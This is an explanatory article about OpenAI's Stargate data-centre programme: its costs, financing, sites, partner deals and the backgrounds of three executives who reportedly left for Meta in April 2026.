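# The move of three OpenAI Stargate executives to Meta in April 2026

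## How an AI company gets data-centre capacity

In April 2026 Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan left OpenAI, where they had helped start Stargate, the company's programme for securing data centres. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) cited unnamed people who said all three were going to Meta. Hoeschele had played a critical part in Stargate, Hemani had worked on computing strategy and business development, and Saharan had been another leader in OpenAI's computing organisation.

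The three executives' job was to obtain compute, the computing capacity, mainly AI chips in data centres, that a company uses to train AI models and run them for customers. OpenAI's executives have said for years that the company has too little. In September 2025, people close to Stargate told Reuters that OpenAI had just delayed launching a product outside the United States because it lacked the compute.

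The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). For scale, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the sites by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, cites a forecast of about 11 GW for New York City's peak summer demand. Gigawatt figures are not always comparable, because companies may count only the computing equipment (IT power) or the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. At Shackelford County, Texas, the builder reports 1.4 GW of IT power, while Epoch AI puts the whole facility at about 2 GW.

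Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Electricity and rent are recurring operating costs. A company that rents its compute has little capex but must make rental payments for years.

### From empty land to running chips

At most Stargate sites, the work begins with a developer, a firm that secures land and power, builds the data centre and leases it to a user. The developer needs a large site and several permits. The first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, covers 1,100 acres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists air-quality, water and building permits as typical. Even a data centre on grid power normally needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute the air.

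Electricity is harder to secure. The chips need so much continuous power that drawing on existing grid capacity is not feasible, according to Fortune (2026), so the developer either waits for a new grid connection or generates its own power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer Crusoe, facing a seven-year wait, bought turbines of a type originally made for passenger aircraft. Vantage, the developer at Shackelford County, ordered more than 670 engines with a combined output of 2.58 GW.

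The building can go up quickly by comparison. Racks of AI chips are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs, and they give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the walls. Even so, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter*, Crusoe's crews worked around the clock at Abilene, finishing the first building shell six months after land clearing began and getting 200 MW running 15 months after breaking ground.

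The building then needs chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. Each Abilene building holds 50,000 of them. Fortune puts the price of each at $25,000 to $40,000, so the chips for one building cost between $1.25 billion and $2 billion. Switches and cables join them into a network, so that thousands can work on the same model. The building provides no compute until the servers are installed, connected and cooled. This happens after a developer's "delivery date", which usually means the day the tenant receives the building.

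A data centre has to be financed long before it earns anything. Lenders typically want a customer to commit to many years of capacity before they will fund one, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, said on the call that customers often have to secure land, power and the building shell two or three years ahead.

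Contracted capacity, meaning the power or servers promised in signed agreements, far exceeds capacity in use. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI servers, had 2.9 GW of contracted power in November 2025 and about 590 MW active, according to its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The Energy Mag reported that the figures were about 3.7 GW and 1.5 GW by the middle of 2026. Stargate had a wider gap, but between operating and planned capacity, and plans are less certain than contracts. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 GW was operating, all of it at Abilene, out of more than 9 GW planned across seven American sites.

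### Build, lease or rent

An AI company can build a data centre itself, lease a facility from a developer and fill it with its own servers, or rent servers from a cloud company. A first-party data centre is one that the AI company develops and controls, alone or with partners. Leased facilities and rented servers both count as rented capacity.

| | Build it yourself | Lease a facility | Rent servers |
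|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the money | The AI company, often with partners | The developer for the building, the AI company for the chips | The cloud company, its landlords and their lenders |
| Who owns the chips | The AI company, or a financing vehicle it pays | Usually the AI company | Usually the cloud company |
| Who bears delay | The AI company | The developer loses rent; the AI company waits, perhaps with chips already bought | The cloud company loses revenue; the AI company waits |
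| Who bears weak demand | The AI company | The AI company until the lease ends, then the developer | The AI company until the contract ends, then the cloud company |
| Control kept by the AI company | Site, design, schedule and chips | Chips and their operation, with some say in the design | Mainly how it uses the servers |

Actual contracts mix these columns, and the parties often keep the terms secret.

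Building a data centre gives a company the most control but requires the most money, which is a particular problem for young companies. NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that the leading AI labs lack the investment-grade financing (borrowing on the terms that lenders give to safe debtors) to secure such sites on their own. Meta is far richer, but it also uses outside money. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes a common method in which a separate company owns the data centre and borrows to pay for it, while the technology company holds a minority stake and signs a long lease. Most of the debt then stays off the technology company's balance sheet. For Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, such a company raised $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity, according to World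 Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. This arrangement reduces what Meta has to pay at the start, but Meta probably still bears most of the risk that demand falls short while the lease runs.

A company that leases data centres depends on its landlord's schedule. CoreWeave rents out servers, but it also leases buildings. According to Alpha Spread's summary, *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a delay at a single third-party data centre led CoreWeave to cut its forecast of 2025 capex by about 40%, to between $12 billion and $14 billion. Most of that spending moved into the next quarter, and the capacity came late.

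An AI company that rents servers can depend on several other firms. At the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets develop the site, Oracle leases it for 18 years and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. At the Milam County, Texas, site, the Japanese investment company SoftBank owns the chips instead, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026). In New Mexico, OpenAI avoids most of the upfront cost, but the other firms' setbacks affect it too. In March 2026 a state office refused permits for part of the gas pipeline that was to supply the site's turbines. In April Oracle and BorderPlex switched to fuel cells, and the developers had to restart the air permit process. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) shows none of the projected 1,750 MW of IT power running at the end of July, with completion expected at the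 end of 2028.

The cloud company in the middle also carries a large risk. Oracle reported $248 billion in additional lease commitments as of November 2025, in a filing quoted by TechRadar. Nearly all of it was for data centres and cloud capacity, over terms of 15 to 19 years. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) calculated that this came to about $14.6 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of Oracle's operating cash flow over the previous twelve months. If a large customer stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. It has since shifted some of the burden of financing hardware to its customers. Oracle (2026) said that in most of the large AI contracts it added in the quarter to February 2026, customers either pay for the GPUs in advance or buy them and supply them to Oracle.

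### What a gigawatt costs

Seetharaman and Wang put the value of a new data centre at roughly $50 billion, of which about $15 billion covers land, buildings and standard equipment, but they didn't give its size. A month earlier, Huang had said in NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to NVIDIA. Subtracting $15 billion from $50 billion also leaves $35 billion, so their Reuters figure almost certainly describes a site of about 1 GW.

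Ten such sites would provide 10 GW and cost $500 billion, the capacity and price first given for Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. On the same split, $150 billion would go on land, buildings and standard equipment, and $350 billion on chips and the hardware around them.

If another firm owns the chips, the AI company has to raise $15 billion per gigawatt instead of $50 billion, or $150 billion for ten gigawatts. If it also leases the building, it needs almost no money at the start and pays a yearly charge instead. That charge can be estimated with Epoch AI's method, which converts a lump sum into equal annual payments, including a return for investors, by multiplying it by 0.24 for servers and networks and by 0.13 for buildings. Servers have the higher factor because they wear out or become obsolete sooner.

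- Chips and related hardware: $35 billion × 0.24 = $8.4 billion a year
- Land, buildings and standard equipment: $15 billion × 0.13 = about $2 billion a year
- Electricity: about $1.3 billion a year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour

That makes nearly $12 billion a year for one gigawatt, before maintenance, taxes and any extra profit the owners can charge. Epoch AI's own model, which assumes cheaper equipment, gives $8.5 billion, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody yet knows how long the current chips will last, and their owner takes the loss if they age quickly. Reuters cited this uncertainty, along with shortages, as a reason chips are harder to finance than buildings.

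Renting can still be cheaper for a company with weak credit, since a stronger firm borrows at lower rates. One unnamed person familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Wang that OpenAI expected to save 10–15% by leasing chips instead of buying them. If that applies to the $35 billion, leasing would save between $3.5 billion and $5.3 billion per gigawatt.

The $50 billion figure is open to dispute. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), and thought that NVIDIA was looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and other uses. The manufacturer Foxconn estimated up to $47 billion for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation, according to Wccftech's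 *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. By August 2026 Huang's figure was $60 billion, with $40 billion of it for NVIDIA. Ten gigawatts could therefore cost from $300 billion to $600 billion, depending on the chips and on whether the gigawatts measure IT power or total power.

### The people who make the deals

A company that wants several gigawatts of capacity needs staff to decide how much to build, lease or rent, and to negotiate with everyone involved. OpenAI's job advertisements show how it divides this work. Compute strategy has the widest remit, which the advertisement for *Business Development Lead, Compute Strategy* lists as energy procurement, real estate, colocation (space in another firm's data centre), cloud providers, chips and their supply chain, and financing. Business development staff find and structure the deals. Infrastructure partnerships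 staff then work with outside firms from site development until the data centre is ready to operate, according to the advertisement for *Infrastructure Partnership Delivery Lead*. In practice the jobs overlap, and much of the work is talking to people. After announcing Stargate in January 2025, OpenAI held hundreds of meetings across North America with firms that might provide land, power or other resources.

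The salaries are high by ordinary standards but small compared with the sums these people handle. In early 2025 Data Center Dynamics found OpenAI offering $340,000 a year, with possible equity, for a manager to buy data-centre equipment and choose contractors, preferably someone with ten years' experience. Improving the terms for one $50 billion site by 1% is worth $500 million. Time matters as much, because on the arithmetic above, a finished gigawatt of capacity standing idle costs its owners nearly $900 million a month in capital charges alone.

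Experience on this scale is also scarce, because the scale is new. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so even veterans have spent most of their careers on much smaller sites. Companies find it quicker to hire from one another than to train people. OpenAI's early recruits for data-centre work came from Google, Microsoft and other firms. One of these recruits, Keith Heyde, had been Meta's head of AI compute and storage supply chain.

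## Stargate and the three executives' part in it, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI recruited people like Heyde because it had relied on the data centres of Microsoft, a long-standing investor. Its models ran mostly on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Christopher Berner, OpenAI's head of compute, had built the company's supercomputing clusters with Microsoft, according to Data Center Dynamics.

### Why OpenAI looked beyond Microsoft

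According to OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, staff began writing down projections of the company's hardware needs in 2017 and thought they might need $10 billion worth. "At that point, you need data centers," he said in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025).

Microsoft provided OpenAI's servers, and until January 2025 it had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's work. OpenAI could therefore grow only as fast as Microsoft added servers. In October 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that a lack of processing power had delayed the company's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. Windows Central recalled a 2024 report that the two companies were planning a huge joint investment. But when OpenAI announced its largest project in January 2025, the lead partner was SoftBank.

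Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on the same day (Nolan, 2025, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*). It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new hosting work first but could go to a rival if Microsoft couldn't meet the need. OpenAI stayed on Azure and said it would continue to increase its use of the service.

### The January 2025 announcement

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Altman appeared at the White House with the president, SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son and Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI described Stargate as a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would start deploying $100 billion immediately.

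The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. The technology partners included Oracle, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the chip designer Arm. The money was private, but Trump offered to help with permissions through emergency declarations.

OpenAI could not have paid for this alone. In the second half of 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion from investors, about a fifteenth of the first $100 billion. The announcement did not say how much each shareholder would contribute, or how much of the total they would borrow. S&P Global (2025) reported that the first $100 billion was said to include projects already under way, among them the campus in Abilene, Texas. It also described widespread doubt that spending on huge clusters of chips could keep growing, both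 because the clusters need so much energy and because of an expected shift from training to inference, the running of finished models for users, which companies can spread over many smaller sites.

The written announcement contained no figure in gigawatts. By July, OpenAI was describing the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI described it as a commitment to secure 10 GW by 2029 and said it had already passed that target. The target was for contracted capacity, not running servers.

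### Abilene and the search for sites

Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI published a request for proposals from firms with land and power, and another request for architects and engineers. Heyde, who had joined from Meta two months earlier, helped run the search. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI wanted to help bring new power to some sites, for instance with new gas plants. OpenAI received more than 300 proposals from over 30 states.

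Abilene was the only campus far enough along to provide compute soon. Crusoe was building it and leasing it to Oracle, and OpenAI was to use the servers. Construction had begun before the joint venture existed. The full campus was to be finished in 2026 and draw 1.2 GW. Oracle began delivering racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips in June 2025. By late July OpenAI was using them for early training and inference, according to its post *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025).

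OpenAI therefore rented its capacity at Abilene, even though the site was Stargate's flagship. It had more say in the design than an ordinary cloud customer would, but it owned neither the building nor the servers. Goldman describes Stargate as OpenAI's push to take a more direct role in designing and expanding infrastructure, while still relying on partners such as Oracle for much of it.

### The Oracle agreement and the dispute with SoftBank

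On 22 July 2025 OpenAI announced that Oracle would develop another 4.5 GW of data center capacity for it in the United States. Together with the Abilene site, this brought the total under development to more than 5 GW, enough to run over two million chips. OpenAI later valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is more than $60 billion a year, over four times OpenAI's reported annual revenue of about $13 billion that autumn.

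The price comes to about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, close to the expected cost of nearly $12 billion calculated in the previous section. The Wall Street Journal had reported a payment of $30 billion a year, which would be less than $7 billion per gigawatt. That figure may have covered only part of the capacity, or the years before all of it was running.

The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Stargate joint venture had scaled back its near-term plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to develop 4.5 more gigawatts* (2025). *Project Stargate Retreats to One Ohio Facility After Data-Center Deals Stall*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the venture had not signed any data-centre contracts six months after the White House event. The venture now aimed to finish one modest facility in Ohio by the end of the year. SoftBank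 and OpenAI disagreed about where to build and how to design the infrastructure, and SoftBank's $30 billion funding commitment had become a point of contention.

OpenAI replied that its partnership with SoftBank had "strong momentum" and that the two companies were moving quickly on site assessments and new designs. It also said that it now expected to exceed the January commitment. Neowin's *OpenAI expands partnership with Oracle for 4.5 GW* treated this reply as debunking the reports, which goes too far. OpenAI had made the 4.5 GW agreement directly with Oracle, so it could be well on the way to 10 GW even if its joint venture with SoftBank had signed nothing. OpenAI's reply named no contract signed by the joint venture.

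SoftBank partly confirmed the reports in August. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that long negotiations with other parties and decisions about locations had slowed the project, according to Seetharaman and Wang. His explanation supports the claims about delay and locations, but the evidence for a quarrel between the partners still comes mainly from the Journal's reporting.

Over the same months OpenAI changed what it meant by Stargate. In July it called Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", covering its work with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave as well as investment from abroad. By September, executives were telling Seetharaman and Wang that the name covered almost everything OpenAI did with chips and data centres, including projects that predated the announcement. "Stargate" alone therefore means OpenAI's whole data-centre effort, while "the Stargate joint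 venture" means the plan of January 2025. It remained unclear exactly what Stargate included. In July OpenAI said Microsoft would provide cloud services through Stargate, but in September executives said Microsoft was not part of it.

The wider meaning of "Stargate" also made the target easier to reach, because a contract with Oracle now counted towards the $500 billion and 10 GW whether or not SoftBank was involved.

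### New sites and chip deals

On 23 September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites at an event in Abilene. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) listed them: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and a Midwestern site the companies had not yet named. The unnamed site turned out to be in Wisconsin, with Vantage as developer.

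Three of the sites were part of the Oracle agreement. OpenAI (2025) said that these sites and a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene could together provide over 5.5 GW, but the expansion fell through in 2026. The other two sites, Lordstown and Milam County, were SoftBank's and could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. SoftBank had already broken ground at Lordstown, on the site of a former car factory. These two sites came closest to the original idea of building with SoftBank, though the plans for them were much smaller than Oracle's.

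OpenAI put Stargate's total at nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion over three years, including Abilene and OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave. But the new Oracle and SoftBank sites add up to over 7 GW even without Abilene's 1.2 GW, so some of the figures must overlap or describe what a site might eventually hold. Another campus, in Michigan, took the plan past 8 GW and $450 billion at the end of October, according to Soni and Sriram of Reuters.

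OpenAI made two unusual deals to get chips for the new buildings. The day before the Abilene event, it announced a partnership with NVIDIA worth up to $100 billion. OpenAI would pay for chips over time instead of buying them outright, and it planned to use the first $10 billion of NVIDIA's cash to raise more money from others. OpenAI had not yet borrowed for its data centres, and executives said that having NVIDIA as a shareholder gave lenders confidence.

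In early October OpenAI agreed to deploy about 6 GW of chips from NVIDIA's rival AMD. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI an option on up to 10% of its shares. AMD's share price rose 24% on the day of the announcement. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Goldman that partnerships normally start small and grow in stages, but Brockman wanted full scale from the beginning.

| Announced in 2025 | Partner | What it was to provide | Terms made public |
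|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | SoftBank, Oracle and MGX | A joint venture to build data centres, later described as 10 GW | $500 billion over four years |
| 22 July | Oracle | 4.5 GW | More than $300 billion over five years |
| 22 September | NVIDIA | Chips that OpenAI pays for over time | Up to $100 billion from NVIDIA |
| 23 September | SoftBank | Up to 1.5 GW at two sites | No separate price |
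| Early October | AMD | Chips for about 6 GW | An option for OpenAI on up to 10% of AMD |
| End of October | Related Digital, as developer | A campus in Michigan | "Multi-billion dollar", without a figure |

Adding up these rows would count some capacity twice, because AMD's and NVIDIA's chips go into data centres that other partners build. According to Goldman, OpenAI's commitments had reached about $1.4 trillion for 30 GW by November, or roughly $47 billion per gigawatt.

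Critics objected that the chip deals moved the same money in a circle. NVIDIA would invest in OpenAI, OpenAI would pay NVIDIA for chips, and NVIDIA had reportedly discussed guaranteeing OpenAI's loans. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, NVIDIA could lose a customer, part of its investment and any money it had guaranteed, all at once. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, called such related-party transactions the unhealthy part of the AI business and said they could artificially prop up company valuations.

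Brockman accepted that OpenAI would need inventive financing and argued that revenue would follow capacity. He said that with ten times the compute, OpenAI might not have ten times the revenue but would come close. He told Heath (2025), in *Q&A*, that there was froth in the market but "serious fundamentals underneath". His argument depends on demand holding up for as long as the contracts last, and nobody could know in 2025 whether it would.

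### Peter Hoeschele

Of the three executives who left in April 2026, Hoeschele has by far the fullest public record. He was a longtime OpenAI employee and had previously been a manager at the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Deep News' *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*. The Information, a technology news site, credits him with a key role in launching Stargate.

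He was working on the question of scale well before Stargate became public. In November 2025 he told Goldman that three years earlier (about the end of 2022) he "kept asking" how much compute OpenAI would need, while people at the company were still debating whether to commit to such a large investment. He said few people anywhere had ever thought about what a gigawatt-scale data centre requires.

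By the autumn of 2025 Hoeschele headed OpenAI's Stargate team and reported to Brockman. TechRadar's *Oracle AI World 2025* (2025) gives his title as vice president for strategy and infrastructure, while Data Centre Magazine (2025) gives it as vice president of industrial compute. Industrial compute was OpenAI's name for the organisation responsible for data centres and supply partnerships. In late November OpenAI appointed Sachin Katti, a former Intel executive, as head of infrastructure, and by March 2026 Hoeschele reported to Katti.

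*OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026) says that Hoeschele led the Stargate joint venture. This is probably a mistake, since Son chaired the joint venture and other accounts say Hoeschele led OpenAI's own team. Hoeschele did not run all of OpenAI's data-centre work either, as Chris Malone led a separate data-centre team and also reported to Brockman.

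Hoeschele appeared on stage with Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-chief executive, at Oracle's annual conference in Las Vegas on 15 October 2025 (*Oracle at Oracle AI World 2025 Keynote*, 2025). Magouyrk asked how OpenAI divided its compute between training models and running them for more than 800 million users. According to The Information, Hoeschele answered, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference." OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point, but he said that models would now ideally run and keep training all the time.

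Data centre planning depends partly on whether models train in bursts or constantly. If training comes in bursts, a company may be able to use the same chips for other work in between. If models train constantly while also serving users, both kinds of work need capacity at once. The Information connected his remarks with test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works out an answer. Using more of it adds to the demand for inference. It also makes remote sites more practical, because a user already waiting for a model to reason will hardly notice a slight network delay. Executives told Seetharaman and Wang in September that most of the work at the sites involved reasoning tasks, so fast response times were less critical.

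It is less clear how much of the dealmaking Hoeschele did himself. He gave much of the credit to his superiors. He told Goldman that Brockman was "some of the secret sauce" in bringing deals together, and that Brockman worked closely with Su and with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. Hoeschele spoke for OpenAI in the announcement of the Michigan campus, which shows that he was responsible for the programme but not that he negotiated the terms.

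### Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan

Hemani and Saharan don't appear to have given any public talks or interviews about their work at OpenAI. Most of what is known about their earlier careers comes from Data Center Dynamics' early 2025 article on Stargate's staff.

Hemani and a colleague, Ryan Brown, had joined OpenAI within the previous two years and managed the financing of infrastructure investments. Hemani's later work in compute strategy and business development may simply have expanded his role, because OpenAI's compute strategy team also handles infrastructure financing. Raising money became one of the main problems of 2025, with chip leases, shares in suppliers and plans to borrow. No published account connects Hemani with a particular deal, though he may well have worked on some of them.

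Saharan joined OpenAI's compute and infrastructure team in September 2024 and worked on Stargate. He came from Microsoft, where he had spent more than three years, most recently extending Azure's bare-metal platform to what he called "the biggest supercomputers the world's ever seen". Bare-metal customers rent a whole physical server, without the software that cloud companies normally use to divide a machine among several customers. Magouyrk told the Las Vegas audience that Oracle had designed its cloud around such servers, partly because they give the customer complete control.

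Saharan therefore knew, from the supplier's side, the kind of service OpenAI was about to use at Abilene, which runs on Oracle's cloud. His background was more technical than Hemani's or Hoeschele's. Almost nothing is documented about his work at OpenAI after the first months, except that The Information and Bloomberg briefly described him as a leader.

All three belonged to a larger team. Benjamin Schwartz, who had worked on the American government's CHIPS semiconductor programme, headed infrastructure partnerships and policy. Iris Shim from Deloitte, Davis Wu from the investment firm TPG, and Eric Ahlstrom, who had directed data-centre engineering at Microsoft, also joined in the last months of 2024. OpenAI was assembling this team before it announced Stargate, and work at Abilene had also begun by then.

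### Recruits from Meta

Some of the most senior recruits came from Meta, which Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan would later join. Heyde had worked at Meta for nearly four years before he moved to OpenAI in November 2024. At Meta he coordinated the supply chain for the company's first cluster of 100,000 GPUs, according to a separate Data Center Dynamics article, and led three teams that dealt with the manufacturers of its AI servers and storage. At OpenAI he oversaw the construction of Stargate's data centres until he left in early 2026.

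Malone followed in March 2025, soon after the Stargate announcement, and became head of data centres, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*. He had been a distinguished engineer at Meta for nearly five years. Before that, he had worked on data-centre infrastructure and computer hardware at Google for almost twelve years.

By July 2025 Brockman had also hired Spas Lazarov, a former director of data-centre engineering at Apple, and two infrastructure engineers from Elon Musk's company xAI. Heyde and Malone, who held two of the most important data-centre jobs at OpenAI, had both come from Meta about a year before Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan left OpenAI for Meta.

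## OpenAI turns from building data centres to renting them, February to April 2026

Heyde and Malone joined OpenAI when it still hoped to own some of its data centres. In February 2026 The Information reported that the company had postponed this plan. Two OpenAI employees said it still intended to build its own data centres, but that this was no longer a near-term priority. Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026) retells the report in detail. The report's account of 2025 relies mostly on unnamed sources.

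### Why OpenAI stopped trying to own its sites

After the White House announcement of January 2025, OpenAI's staff travelled around the United States looking for land for campuses of 800 MW to 1.2 GW, with power available in 2026 or 2027. The Stargate joint venture was little help because it had no staff of its own, and within weeks OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank were disagreeing about who should do what. Some executives suggested making it an independent company that would build data centres and lease them to OpenAI. They also discussed using it to raise money for chips, but neither plan went ahead.

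OpenAI's credit was the main obstacle when it calculated what its own sites would cost. Lenders offered much better terms if a safer tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease and passed the capacity on to OpenAI. Wallstreetcn also reports that lenders refused to finance OpenAI's plan at all, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, drawing on the same report, describes a significant premium. The premium is more likely, because OpenAI's executives seem to have been comparing the prices of two arrangements.

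In spring 2025 the Stargate team met Oracle's executives, including Magouyrk, and settled on the outline of the 4.5 GW agreement. It covered several campuses, so a setback at one would do less damage to the whole plan. Within about two months OpenAI paused its own building plans. Oracle took over sites that OpenAI had been considering, including the Vantage campus in Wisconsin. The two companies also agreed to share any savings and the cost of delays and overruns, so OpenAI carries some of a builder's risk at sites it doesn't own.

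After announcing the Oracle agreement in July, OpenAI tried again to build its own data centre. It wanted the 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas, to be its first. It had drawn up plans for the site early in 2025, but halted construction during the Oracle talks and lost its general contractor because of the delay. SoftBank wanted to develop and own the same campus, so the Stargate team flew to Japan several times in September and October to negotiate with Masayoshi Son.

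In the end, OpenAI and SoftBank agreed that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, would develop and own the Milam County campus. OpenAI would sign a long lease and control the design, deciding how to group and cool the chips, arrange the racks and supply the power. The companies broke ground in October. On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank announced that each had invested $500 million in SB Energy. The campus is a hybrid of a first-party site and a rented one, and OpenAI hoped to use the agreement as a template for others.

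OpenAI probably now has design authority over only some of the campuses it occupies. Tom's Hardware reports that it has this authority at every campus, but Wallstreetcn reports special design rights in only some of its agreements. OpenAI also gained more say over the chips. In October 2025 it announced preliminary terms with the chip company Broadcom for 10 GW of chips that OpenAI would design.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that using cloud partners kept the company's balance sheet light. She left open how much OpenAI might build for itself in three years. DigiTimes likewise reports that OpenAI's own facilities remained a long-term goal. Friar's remarks support the report's conclusion but don't confirm its details about lenders or the talks in Japan. According to EMSNow's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party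 Stargate data centers*, the Financial Times was reporting by late April that OpenAI had in practice given up on the joint venture.

### The spending forecasts and the planned share listing

On 20 February 2026, Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. The company had previously spoken of commitments of more than $1.4 trillion, but over a longer period, ending in 2033 according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans*. Spread evenly from 2026, the old plan comes to $175 billion a year and the new one to $120 billion, a cut of about a third. If OpenAI had planned to increase its spending each year, the cut before 2030 would be smaller than that.

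The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its forecast of compute spending up to 2030 from $450 billion to $665 billion. In 2025 the company had to buy expensive compute at the last minute, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services) was lower than expected.

These totals may not measure the same thing. Deep News describes the $665 billion as spending on cloud servers, which is mostly rent, while the $1.4 trillion is close to the full price of building and equipping 30 GW of data centres. At the yearly cost of nearly $12 billion per gigawatt estimated earlier, $600 billion would pay for an average of about 10 GW over five years. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to The Deep Dive, so even the lower forecast implied rapid growth. Most of the 1.9 GW must have come from cloud companies' other data centres, because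 the American Stargate campuses had only about 0.6 GW running even in April 2026.

OpenAI was relying on its revenue to grow even faster. Ghaffary's source said the company expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. Friar had put annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at just over $20 billion in 2025, so the forecast required a roughly fourteenfold increase in five years.

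Until then OpenAI needed investors' money. In late March it closed a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). NVIDIA had offered $100 billion in September 2025 on the condition that OpenAI deploy NVIDIA's chips in stages, but the two companies had still not signed a final agreement in December. By February NVIDIA was reportedly moving towards buying $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead, without that condition.

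Analysts expected OpenAI to hold an initial public offering (IPO) as early as the last quarter of 2026. A company preparing for an IPO has good reason to show that it can control its spending, and renting data centres keeps the upfront cost down. But reporters and analysts have only inferred a link between the IPO and the shift to renting. The IPO can't have started the shift, because lenders' terms had already led OpenAI to pause its own building plans in 2025.

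### The dropped expansion at Abilene

On 6 March 2026 Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies would not enlarge the Abilene campus. They had been talking to Crusoe, the developer, since mid-2025 about expanding it from 1.2 GW to about 2.0 GW. According to the full text in Insurance Journal (2026), people familiar with the talks said they collapsed after disagreements over financing and OpenAI's often-changing demand forecasts complicated them.

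Oracle and Crusoe had also had trouble at the existing site earlier in the year, when winter weather affected some of the liquid-cooling equipment and buildings went offline for days. Unnamed people said this had strained relations between the two companies. Both replied that their relationship was strong, and Oracle called reports of delays at Abilene inaccurate, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*.

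Katti responded for OpenAI on X, writing that the company had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He added that OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under development, including the one in Wisconsin, where the first steel beams had gone up that week.

The Information gave a slightly different account on 9 March. It reported that OpenAI had declined the extra space several weeks earlier. Oracle then planned to go ahead with the expansion for another AI customer but dropped the idea, according to a person involved in the talks.

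These accounts are mostly consistent. Katti's explanation is credible, since the 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle remained on track and work was going ahead elsewhere. But he didn't say why the other locations were better, and the difficulties over financing and forecasts could be the reason. He had described the forecasting problem himself, telling Bloomberg in remarks that The Deep Dive quotes that building takes about three years, "but our needs are changing every three months". Such a customer is hard to plan for when a developer or lender has to commit for 15 years.

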